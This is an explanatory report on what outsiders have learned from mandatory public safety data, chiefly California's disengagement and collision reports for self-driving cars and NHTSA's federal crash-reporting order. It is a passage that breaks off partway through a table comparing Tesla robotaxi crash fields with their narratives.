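# What Outsiders Have Learned from Safety Data That Companies Must Publish

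## How mandatory safety reporting is meant to inform the public

Mandatory safety reporting requires companies to tell a government agency about accidents, injuries or hazards connected with their products and workplaces. Agencies have long used these reports to write rules and decide where to send inspectors. Some laws also make the reports public. In the United States, such laws cover toxic chemicals that factories release (the Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known model), side effects of medicines, workplace injuries and, more recently, robotaxi crashes. California and New York now also require reports from developers of the most capable AI systems.

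The schemes that matter most here publish record-level data, meaning a separate record for each event, product or site, and not only totals or summaries. People can learn little from a national total beyond whether it rose or fell. With individual records, an outsider can sort by manufacturer, read what happened in each case and match the data against other sources. An outsider is anyone other than the reporting company or the regulator that collects the reports, such as a researcher, journalist, advocacy group or investor.

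### Telling the regulator and telling everyone

Beierle (2003), in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure*, sorted disclosure rules by who receives the information. A firm may have to collect it only for its own use, give it to a regulator, share it with nearby residents, or publish it online. Much safety information stops at the regulator. Americans can in principle request most of it under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, but few non-specialists manage to get it and understand it.

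Hospitals can be required to report safety problems to a regulator without the public learning much. In the late 1990s at least a third of US states had some system for reporting serious harm to patients. *Error Reporting Systems*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 1999 study of medical mistakes, draws on interviews with 13 of these states. Filing a report did not automatically make any information public. Florida could publish only a statewide summary that named no hospital. New York planned to publish the number of reports from each hospital, but nothing about individual reports. This limited release might have mattered less if the states had studied the reports closely, but few looked for general trends, partly because they lacked money and partly because the reports were too inconsistent to combine. Outsiders could not do this analysis for them.

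Voluntary schemes, by contrast, usually cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and usually promise confidentiality and no punishment. The idea is that people will report their own mistakes more readily if nobody can use the report against them. The longest-standing example is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted both mandatory and voluntary schemes, kept separate, because it is hard for one scheme both to hold people to account and to get them to share what they have learned. Under its plan, the public would see the results of analysing serious cases, while the law would protect voluntary reports from use in lawsuits. The drawback of voluntary schemes for outsiders is that they have nothing to check.

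Sharing information only with neighbours can also come close to secrecy. A 1990 law made chemical plants describe their worst possible accident and how far the harm would spread. Security agencies feared that terrorists would use the descriptions to pick targets, and in 1999 Congress restricted the public to paper copies. Residents who showed identification could read these in about 50 federal reading rooms and at local planning agencies, but could not copy them or take them away. Most local emergency planning committees reported no requests from citizens for the plants' risk plans. Beierle argues that the restriction largely cut out the press and advocacy groups, who might have told residents that the descriptions existed.

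### From a crash to a public file

Suppose a law requires operators of driverless taxis to report every collision that damages property, and requires a regulator to publish the reports. One of the taxis brakes for a plastic bag, and a van runs into the back of it. The collision is the reporting trigger, the event or threshold that obliges a company to file a report.

Next, someone at the company has to notice the collision and decide whether a scuffed bumper counts as damage. Underreporting begins at this step, when the company fails to file events that meet the trigger, or files them late or in the wrong category. It is worst where events are hard to see or classify. According to *Error Reporting Systems*, Colorado's hospital scheme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. The increase is unlikely to mean that the hospitals had become that much more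 dangerous.

The company then submits a form. It has fixed fields, such as date, place, speed and injuries, which readers can add up and compare. It also has a free-text narrative of what happened, which is the only part that mentions the plastic bag.

Parts of a report may be redacted, or removed, before publication, usually as confidential business information. The amount removed varies widely. When Massachusetts and New Jersey made factories report their use of chemicals, industry warned of corporate spying, but Beierle found that only about 1 to 2 percent of reporting facilities claimed confidentiality. For consumer products, by contrast, the law limits the ability of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US product safety regulator, even to name a manufacturer or product. If the company objects, the agency faces long and costly litigation, and according to the advocacy group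 Public Citizen it usually settles for a vague warning.

Publication can come late. *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution*, from the Transparency Policy Project, notes that factory-by-factory figures on toxic releases for 2004 reached the public in April 2006. Once the data are published, anyone can reuse them, but those who do are seldom the people at risk. In *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, Graham and Miller (2001) describe Scorecard, a website that the group Environmental Defense launched in 1998. It merged the official pollution data with other databases so that residents could enter a zip code and see local sources of pollution. Reporters or advocates had previously needed months to do the same job.

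Anyone who reuses such a file has to work out what a count of reports means. For example, two hypothetical taxi fleets are equally safe, each with 2 serious collisions and 8 minor bumps per million miles. Fleet A drives 4 million miles and Fleet B drives 1 million. Fleet A's staff don't count minor bumps as damage, so they leave them out, while Fleet B's staff report every collision.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
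|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 4 million | 1 million |
| Collisions that happened | 40 | 10 |
| Reports filed | 8 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 2 | 10 |

If both fleets had reported every collision, the public file would have shown 40 for Fleet A and 10 for the other, and Fleet A would have looked four times as dangerous only because it drove more. Dividing by exposure corrects for this. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an event could have happened, such as miles driven, doses given or hours worked. But dividing by exposure doesn't correct for the difference in reporting. Although the two fleets actually filed nearly equal numbers of reports, dividing by miles makes the fleet that reported carefully look five times worse than the one that didn't.

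Now suppose a newspaper runs a story about Fleet A, and its nervous staff start to report every scratch. The next year, its count rises from 8 to 40, even though the same cars are driving on the same streets. This is stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity or attention with no rise in the underlying harm. A reader who knows only the counts would mistake the increase for a safety crisis.

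### When disclosure works

The best-known explanation of why publishing safety data should make anyone safer comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on the question at Harvard. They study targeted transparency, which *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) defines as government requiring companies or agencies to disclose information in a standard format in order to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. General right-to-know laws, by contrast, often treat access as an end in itself.

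*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes six steps: (1) a disclosure scheme is introduced; (2) it produces new information; (3) users take in the information and weigh it; (4) they act differently; (5) companies notice and work out what this means for them; and (6) companies respond. For this to work, the information has to become "embedded" in what users already do, so it must be worth having, easy to understand, and available when and where they make the choice. The users' reaction must also become embedded in the companies' decisions, so managers must be able to detect it, and it must affect something they care about, such as sales or reputation.

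Disclosure can change people's behaviour without achieving the law's purpose. Congress required nutrition labels in order to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. If a shopper uses the label to pick biscuits low in calories and high in saturated fat, it has changed her behaviour but has not been effective in the paper's sense, because her choice does nothing to reduce those illnesses.

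They rated eight American schemes on this basis. They judged company financial reports, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage lending data highly effective. Nutrition labels, toxic release reports and chemical hazard sheets for workers were rated moderately effective, and hospital error reporting and advance notice of plant closures ineffective. The hospital information was important, but few people can take their time choosing a hospital, and patients went on relying on doctors, friends and family. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) surveyed eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

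Later research has challenged one of the three successes. In 1998, Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C on cards displayed in their windows. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that diners responded to the grades, that inspection scores rose, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. They found that Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

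In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline relative to the state as a whole but concede that it is statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. This is a large concession because the rival explanation is a regional outbreak. Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on diners and inspection scores, so the cards may well have changed behaviour, but the evidence that the cards kept people out of hospital is now weak.

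Mortgage lending data are a better guide to how record-level safety data might be used than restaurant cards are, since passengers don't search a crash database before getting into a taxi. A 1975 law, strengthened in 1989, makes banks disclose their lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. In Fung and colleagues' account of why the law worked, ordinary borrowers play little part. Advocacy groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks, and regulators considered the data when a bank wanted permission for a merger. These users were few and expert, and banks could anticipate when they would have leverage.

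### Learning something and changing something

Outsiders may learn something true from disclosure, and companies may change their behaviour because of it. These two results are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Beierle calls the gain in knowledge a substantive benefit and the improvement in conduct an instrumental one.

Mining is the clearest case of conduct improving without new facts, and it supports the idea of embedding better than the restaurant evidence does. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared their mines with mines whose owners had no such duty. The records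 were already public on the mine safety regulator's website, so the study isolates the effect of repeating them in financial reports. Safety citations fell by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Investors had apparently not been reading the regulator's website. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when an order about an imminent danger also appeared in a financial filing as when it appeared on the website alone.

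In 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency opened a database of compliance records for around 625 industrial facilities. The agency's enforcement staff found it useful, and environmental groups used it to expose compliance problems and lobby governments. Beierle found that compliance improved in some areas but stayed the same or got worse in more.

Companies may also learn from their own paperwork. In a survey of 434 firms under the Massachusetts chemical-use law, 70 percent said that drawing up the required plans had helped them find ways to use less of the chemicals. Much of the fall in waste and emissions in Massachusetts and New Jersey came before anyone had analysed the data and made it widely available. So outsiders may not have caused a drop in reported harm that follows a disclosure law. The drop may also not be real, if companies have only changed how they estimate or classify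 what they report.

### Three tests of useful scrutiny

Three questions apply to every public file, whether it records crashes, drug reactions or factory emissions. Did outsiders find something that the regulator or the public did not know? Did later evidence confirm it? Did anyone act on it? Acting on a finding that later evidence does not confirm is worse than having no finding. Confirmation matters most for a file like that of the two taxi fleets, where a striking difference can come entirely from the way people fill in forms.

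The Rock 'n Play Sleeper, an infant bed that Fisher-Price had sold since 2009, passes all three tests, but only because of a clerical mistake. In May 2018 the CPSC warned of deaths in inclined sleepers, but the alert did not identify specific products in a way that helped most parents, as the Consumer Federation of America (2023) complains. The agency had records of the deaths but was legally restricted in naming manufacturers, a restriction its staff had been breaching by accident. In *Section 6b information disclosure*, the CPSC acknowledges that it has improperly released information about roughly 11,000 manufacturers since 2017.

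One recipient, the magazine Consumer Reports, noticed fatal incidents involving the sleeper, and its investigation tied the product to at least 32 infant deaths. According to Consumer Reports' *CR statement regarding CPSC information disclosure*, an official asked the magazine not to publish, and the agency then demanded that it return or destroy the data. The magazine refused. Fisher-Price and the agency issued a warning on April 5, 2019, and the magazine published its story on April 8. On April 12, Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls Rock ‘n Play Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths* (2019).

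On the first test, the discovery was news more to parents than to the regulator, which already had the reports. The magazine had the names, which the public lacked. The recall notice confirmed that infants had died in the product, and the count kept growing. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2021) later obtained thousands of internal documents from five manufacturers of such sleepers. By January 2023, CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023) put the number of deaths associated with the sleeper at over 90. Eight of those infants died after the recall, which, according to the statement, gave owners too little reason to return the sleepers and made returning them too much trouble.

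## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report how often a human had to take over. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test, whether the car or its safety driver starts it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles published the reports every year, and journalists used them to rank the companies. Researchers spent a decade trying to find causes and trends in them. California also required reports of collisions, which were easier to learn from.

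### What companies had to file

Every company with a testing permit filed a report once a year. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) describes the rule as covering disengagements that concerned technology failures and safe operation and that required the test driver to take manual control immediately. For each one, the company gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who or what started it, and a short description of the cause. On early versions of the form, companies were also asked how long the driver took to regain control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Companies also reported their test mileage, so readers had a measure of exposure from the start.

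The last full set of reports covers more than 9 million test miles between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The first set covered about a twentieth of that mileage. The reports exclude simulation, private roads, other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. When a company moves on from testing, its most mature driving therefore no longer appears in the reports.

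The case for counting disengagements was that a car that needs less help presumably drives better, and that testing should improve it by exposing bugs and supplying training data. Banerjee and colleagues expected a mature system to keep adding miles with hardly any new disengagements. Google's figures seemed to fit this expectation. Automotive Fleet noted that the company had reported an increase in the distance between disengagements of one type, from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 miles a year later.

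Journalists drew stronger conclusions from the reports. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, wrote that a self-driving car had failed about every three hours in California the previous year. Stumpf, in *Apple’s Semi-Autonomous Program Ranks Dead-Last in Human Intervention Statistics*, used the figures to rank companies.

### What researchers found

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which ran from September 2014 to November 2015. Seven companies filed, and Google's cars drove 92 percent of the 460,097 miles. The most common cause was "system failure", which covered both hardware and software. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. Across 652 system failures, their drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after the car alerted them, about as long as drivers in an earlier study took to brake.

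Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as a company's cars covered more miles, and they attributed this to growing trust in the technology. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in reaction times.

Banerjee and colleagues added another year of data, for a total of 5,328 disengagements by 12 companies over 1.1 million miles. Much of their work was clerical. Each company used its own format and the DMV released scanned images, so the team ran the scans through text-recognition software and built a dictionary of phrases that pointed to particular faults. A program then matched each description to the fault with which it shared the most keywords. (Later researchers could skip some of this: Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP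 Pipeline*, produced a consolidated database of the reports from 2014 to 2020.)

The main result was that machine learning caused 64 percent of all disengagements. Failures to perceive the surroundings made up about 44 percent, and poor planning and control about 20 percent. But this rests on fewer reports than it seems to. The paper breaks down causes for only five companies, and sets aside Tesla because nearly all its descriptions were too vague to classify. The other four filed 1,431 of the 5,328 reports, and combining their percentages gives 64 percent almost exactly. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which together filed nearly two thirds of the reports, are missing from the breakdown. The method also filed under machine learning a Waymo takeover that the company had blamed on a "recklessly behaving road user". (Waymo is the later name of Google's self-driving project.)

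Banerjee and colleagues found that the median number of disengagements per mile fell at most companies, and fell nearly eightfold at Waymo over three years. Bosch's rate rose, though the company described all its disengagements as planned tests. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, studied trends in disengagements and what triggered them over much the same period. They called the data fragmented and identified several shortcomings in the regulations.

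The largest recent study, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), comes from a research centre at the US Department of Transportation. It examined all 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. Human drivers started 86 percent of the disengagements, sometimes out of caution. The most common cause, at 24 percent, was a failure to predict what other road users would do. Planning accounted for 21 percent, and perception and system faults for 17 percent each.

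Apple dominates this data too, with 62 percent of the reports. Based on the shares that Khan and colleagues give for each company, Apple also filed about 97 percent of the reports in the prediction category. The finding that prediction is the leading cause of disengagements therefore applies to Apple's test cars in those two years and is almost no evidence about other companies' cars. At Motional, another developer, system faults accounted for at least 90 percent of reports in both years.

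Khan and colleagues also tried sorting the descriptions with language models. The larger model agreed with the human reviewers on about 95 percent of the 2023 reports, but on fewer than 80 percent when each distinct description was counted once. The two figures differ because companies reused descriptions so often that only 4 percent of reports had a distinct one. Software can now do in minutes the sorting that took earlier teams months, but it can't supply details that companies left out of their reports.

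### Which findings hold up

Reporting varies so much that few of the findings about causes are reliable. A partial exception is that the software misjudged situations more often than it broke down. A study of the 2021 reports, which Khan and colleagues review, attributed 69 percent of disengagements to such misjudgments and 14 percent to outright faults. Khan and colleagues' own figures for 2022 and 2023 show the same pattern, and so do Banerjee and colleagues' figures. The pattern holds for the pooled reports but not for every company, as Motional's reports show.

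The evidence that humans start most disengagements is stronger for later years than for early ones. DEKRA's *Many Causes for Disengagement from Highly Automated Driving* found that humans started more than 80 percent, close to the figure from Khan and colleagues. In the early reports, the split was closer to even, and Volkswagen attributed all its disengagements to the car.

Reaction times are the easiest figures to compare between companies, because the DMV defined them as the time between two observable moments, the alert to the driver and the driver taking control. Banerjee and colleagues found an average of 0.85 seconds, but this is weak confirmation because their data include those that Dixit and colleagues had used. The reports still contain oddities, including a reaction time of nearly four hours from Volkswagen.

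A fast reaction is also not necessarily a safe one. Reaction time is measured from the alert, so it excludes any time the driver needs to notice a danger that the car has not detected. The drivers in these cars were trained testers whose job was to pay attention. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, put 40 drivers in a simulator in which the automation switched itself off. The car then drifted out of its lane in 69 percent of cases, but all but one of the drivers described the takeover as successful.

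The falling rates are harder to assess. Within one company, a decline might well reflect better software if the company kept testing on the same kinds of road and counting disengagements in the same way. Outsiders usually couldn't check either condition. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that rates may fall because drivers come to trust a car more, even if the system has not changed. DEKRA reports that disengagements started by drivers rose slightly between 2014 and 2019. This could mean that drivers trusted the cars less, or that they had learned the cars' limits from experience.

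### Why miles per disengagement failed as a ranking

In 2018, Apple's cars averaged about one mile per disengagement. In 2019, they averaged 118 miles, according to a February 2020 article in Claims Journal, and Apple drove far fewer test miles. It seems unlikely that the software improved a hundredfold in one year, and a company could raise its figure in several ways without improving its software.

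A hypothetical company drives 10,000 miles in San Francisco, where its test drivers take control 200 times, and 10,000 miles on freeways, where they take control 20 times. At first, it reports every takeover. Then it reports only the 10% that it classifies as dangerous based on simulations. Finally, it moves its city testing to Arizona.

| What the company does | California miles | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
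|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every takeover | 20,000 | 220 | 91 |
| Reports only takeovers that it judges dangerous | 20,000 | 22 | 909 |
| Also moves city testing to Arizona | 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 |

The published figure has improved 55-fold, and the cars drive exactly as they did before.

Google replayed its drivers' takeovers in a simulator to see what would have happened if the drivers had not intervened. Of the 69 takeovers it reported in the first period, 13 would have ended in a collision, according to Dixit and colleagues. Waymo continued the practice and disregarded takeovers where nothing bad would have followed, according to Khan and colleagues, who also found that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Simulation is a sensible way to find dangerous errors. But it meant that the takeovers Waymo made public depended on its own model of the world, and a company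 that reported every time a driver braked out of caution looked worse by comparison.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California's disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 with the state's collision reports. Some disengagements that companies mentioned when reporting a crash did not appear in their annual disengagement reports. Because they were connected with a collision, these should have been among the hardest to overlook. The number of less memorable disengagements missing from the reports is unknown.

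Cruise, the self-driving company backed by General Motors, did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and others also tested in suburbs and on freeways. Companies tested in Arizona and Florida partly because those states did not require disclosure. The developer Aurora shifted much of its work to simulation and ran more than 750,000 virtual tests a day. Tesla reported a single 12-mile automated drive in 2019 with no disengagements, which would give it a perfect score in a ranking by miles per disengagement.

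The narratives in the reports are only sometimes detailed enough to help correct for these differences. In one, Nissan wrote that the car had not detected the vehicle ahead, but others gave almost no information. Boggs and colleagues, as summarised by Khan and colleagues, began with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and excluded about 147,000, largely because two companies had described every human intervention as "operator takeover". One company gave the cause of a disengagement as "too big rain", according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*.

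Ranking companies this way could also have made testing more dangerous. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving team before he led Aurora, argued that test drivers would feel pressure not to intervene if the public judged companies by their disengagement rates. The reports can't show how often drivers held back, because they don't record decisions not to take over.

By 2020 the leading companies were openly criticizing the measure. Waymo said the measure gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called the idea that disengagements showed readiness for commercial service "a myth" and suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead. The DMV said it had never intended the reports to be used to compare companies.

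The best reply to these objections was that, as Claims Journal pointed out, Americans had no other standardised measure of the technology. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, accepted some of the objections but called others "disingenuous", because the companies complaining about missing context were not adequately explaining their own disengagements, though the rule already required them to. He had a point, and the reports could support modest conclusions. John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog argued from the 2017 figures that the cars were not ready for the road without a human supervising them. He could conclude this without ranking the companies, because test drivers were still having to step in.

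### What the collision reports showed

California gave companies ten business days to report any accident that damaged property, injured someone or killed someone. Physical damage was harder for a company's engineers to dispute than the need for a takeover, particularly when the owner of the other car had seen the damage too.

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs all 26 collisions that companies reported between September 2014 and March 2017. Most were minor, and in 60 percent the vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 miles per hour. Rear-end collisions made up 62 percent, nearly always with the self-driving car in front. The self-driving car was at fault in only 4 of the 26 collisions.

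Favarò and colleagues compared the 62 percent share of rear-end crashes with about 30 percent for conventional vehicles, and suggested that self-driving cars were good at preventing every other type of crash. That may be part of the explanation, but the cars may also have moved in ways that led other drivers to hit them. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo car that stopped before a right turn and then crept forward so that its sensors could see the cross traffic. The driver behind assumed that it was going, moved off and hit it. The law blames the driver behind in such a crash, as it almost always does in California, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. So the finding that the cars were rarely at fault is little evidence that other drivers could anticipate what they would do.

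Later work supports this second reading. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) covers several further analyses of the California reports. One again found that rear-end collisions were the most common type, and another concluded that in the most typical crash, the automated car stopped suddenly and another vehicle hit it. Outsiders had already identified this specific, fixable problem from two dozen short reports.

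The comparison with conventional cars is less secure. Two of the 26 reports record no damage and no injury at all, so companies were evidently reporting contacts that a private motorist would forget by dinner time. If ordinary crash statistics miss many gentle bumps from behind, the gap between 62 and 30 percent will look larger than it is. (Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers raises the same difficulty.)

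A reporting rule triggered by a physical event also does not establish what part the automation played in a crash. A human was driving in 10 of the 26 collisions, including six in which the test driver had taken over beforehand. But the reports stated which mode the car was in, so readers could set these cases aside or study them separately. They could not do this with disengagements that a company had decided not to count, because those were missing from the reports.

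### The 2026 rules

The California DMV adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions took effect at once, and the department is phasing in others. The regulations end disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Commenters had asked for the change, arguing that companies were spending effort on routine deactivations unrelated to safety, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

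When the department explained the repeal, it described the old rule as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That is broader than how Banerjee and colleagues understood the rule, and much broader than what Waymo reported. After more than a decade, the regulator and Waymo, the company with the most test miles, apparently still disagreed about what counted as a disengagement.

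Companies must now report several kinds of event instead. The definitions below are based on the DMV's reasons for the rules and its February 2026 description of them, shortly before it adopted them.

| Event | What triggers a report | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably, and the human driver takes over | Testing and deployment with a driver |
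| Immobilisation | A driverless car comes to a halt and needs manual intervention | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing, with or without a driver |
| Traffic violation | A police officer issues a notice to the company | Testing and deployment |

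Companies must also report collisions, in line with the federal crash reporting order, and the miles they drive in both testing and deployment. The mileage requirement fixes a serious gap in the old data, which did not cover fleets once they entered commercial service. The new rules may not last in their present form. The law firm Covington reports that the California Teamsters union has promised legal action and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

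Most of these triggers leave companies less room for judgement than the old one did. A sensor can measure hard braking, and a police officer decides whether to issue a notice. Neither count directly measures danger. A car should brake hard when a child runs into the road, for example, so a reader would still need to know why it braked. The hard-braking requirement also applies only to testing, so it doesn't cover the robotaxis that carry paying passengers.

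It is not yet clear how much of this outsiders will see. In its April announcement, the DMV named transparency as a benefit of the rules but did not say which of the new records it will publish. In its statement of reasons, the department presents the monthly and quarterly data mainly as a way to help its own oversight. If it does not publish the records, researchers will have no replacement for the old public dataset, poor as it was.

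"System failure" is the closest replacement for a disengagement, and it leaves companies similar discretion. A company has to decide whether something malfunctioned, whether this stopped the system from driving reliably, and whether the test driver took over for that reason or merely felt uneasy. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver grabs the wheel. If every sensor and processor worked as designed, one company might call this a failure and another a precaution. In the 2021 reports, misjudgements and other shortcomings outnumbered outright faults by about five to one, so a company that counted only outright faults could leave out most of these events.

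## Federal crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes nationwide. Its Standing General Order covers commercial service as well as testing, including the paid robotaxi trips that California's disengagement reports left out. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) describes it as the only national crash-reporting requirement for automated vehicles. How much outsiders could learn from a report has depended mostly on its narrative, which companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

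### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task under set conditions, as in a robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver must supervise. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had one of these results:

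| Deadline | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | Death, someone taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle towed | The same, except towing |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, subject to a $1,000 threshold with exceptions | None |

Without the 30-second rule, a company could leave out a crash because the driver had grabbed the wheel two seconds before impact. But the rule also covers crashes that had little to do with the automation. If a driver switches the system off, drives by hand for 25 seconds and then runs a red light, the crash still counts. So "engaged" doesn't mean that the system was driving at the moment of impact or that it caused the crash.

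The deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report the crash even if it has not verified the claim, so it cannot delay a report while it investigates. Crashes that the company never hears of still go unreported. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, warns that many Level 2 cars record little about a crash or cannot send what they record to the manufacturer. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

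Tesla files roughly 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, by the electric vehicle news site Electrek. FSD is "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system. Electrek accepts that Tesla owners probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's customers. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so the 85 percent share is very weak evidence about whether Tesla's systems are more dangerous.

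NHTSA updates the public files every month. Each report lists the company, the model, the month and city, the type of road, the vehicle's speed, what it collided with, the worst injury and whether the system was engaged. The agency removes the exact day and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for), and the narrative.

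The company must bracket the specific words in the narrative that it considers confidential. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow, but it withholds the text covered by a properly filed claim until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Even a claim that is far too broad can therefore keep a narrative from the public until then.

### What changed in 2025, and what NHTSA refused to change in 2026

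Under the previous version of the federal reporting order, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to update the report within ten days, according to NHTSA. They had until the middle of the next month to report every other crash of a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS) that involved an injury or any property damage (NHTSA, 2021).

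The 2025 amendment extended the reporting deadline from one day to five. It no longer requires companies to report a Level 2 crash only because a vehicle was towed. It also shortened the form and dropped the monthly report for companies with nothing to report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that complying with the order now takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and costs about $2.4 million in labour.

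The $1,000 threshold is the change that matters most to outsiders. A company must still report damage below that amount if its vehicle was the only one in the crash, or if its vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. The threshold therefore mainly excludes minor crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi. NHTSA says it wanted to exclude many of these because "fender benders" seldom give it anything to act on.

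Excluding minor crashes is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but outsiders in California learned from such crashes that self-driving cars stopped and crept forward in ways that other drivers misread. The new rule also makes trends harder to follow. The number of robotaxi reports could fall after June 2025 even if the cars crash just as often, and the company itself estimates whether the damage will exceed $1,000.

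In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order and received fourteen, four of them from the same person. Most supported the extension but wanted changes. In May, the agency announced that it would keep the order as it was. It gave these reasons for rejecting the main requests for more information:

- **Near misses.** Reporting them would add to companies' work.
- **Mileage.** The order is an early-warning system, and NHTSA did not design it for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates.
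- **Independent verification.** Checking reports before companies file them would delay them. NHTSA already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

The agency also kept Level 2 systems in the order, despite one commenter's proposal to drop them, because reports on those systems had informed many investigations. It kept the 30-second rule partly so that people could compare new reports with old ones, although its new damage threshold made such comparisons harder.

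The argument about cost is stronger for near misses than for mileage. According to NHTSA, a crash report takes two hours and costs about $250. A large fleet might have many near misses to report, depending on the definition, but it would need to report only one mileage figure a month.

Commenters including IIHS and Consumer Reports (2026) raised concerns about confidentiality or the accuracy of the public reports. NHTSA replied that the law bars it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential. The reporting requirement expires in April 2028 unless the agency turns the order into a permanent regulation, which it plans to do.

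### Tesla's robotaxis before and after the redactions

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 17 reportable crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Tesla redacted every narrative in full, arguing that disclosure would cause it financial harm. It was the only ADS operator that published no narratives, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed ones. In May 2026, Tesla refiled all 17 reports with the narratives public, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarised each one.

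Readers could already see the other fields, including speed and what the car hit. The table compares those fields with the narratives for six of the crashes.

| Crash | What the other fields showed | What the narrative added |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Fixed object, 8 mph, minor injury | The car would not move, so a remote operator took over and drove it over a curb into a metal fence |
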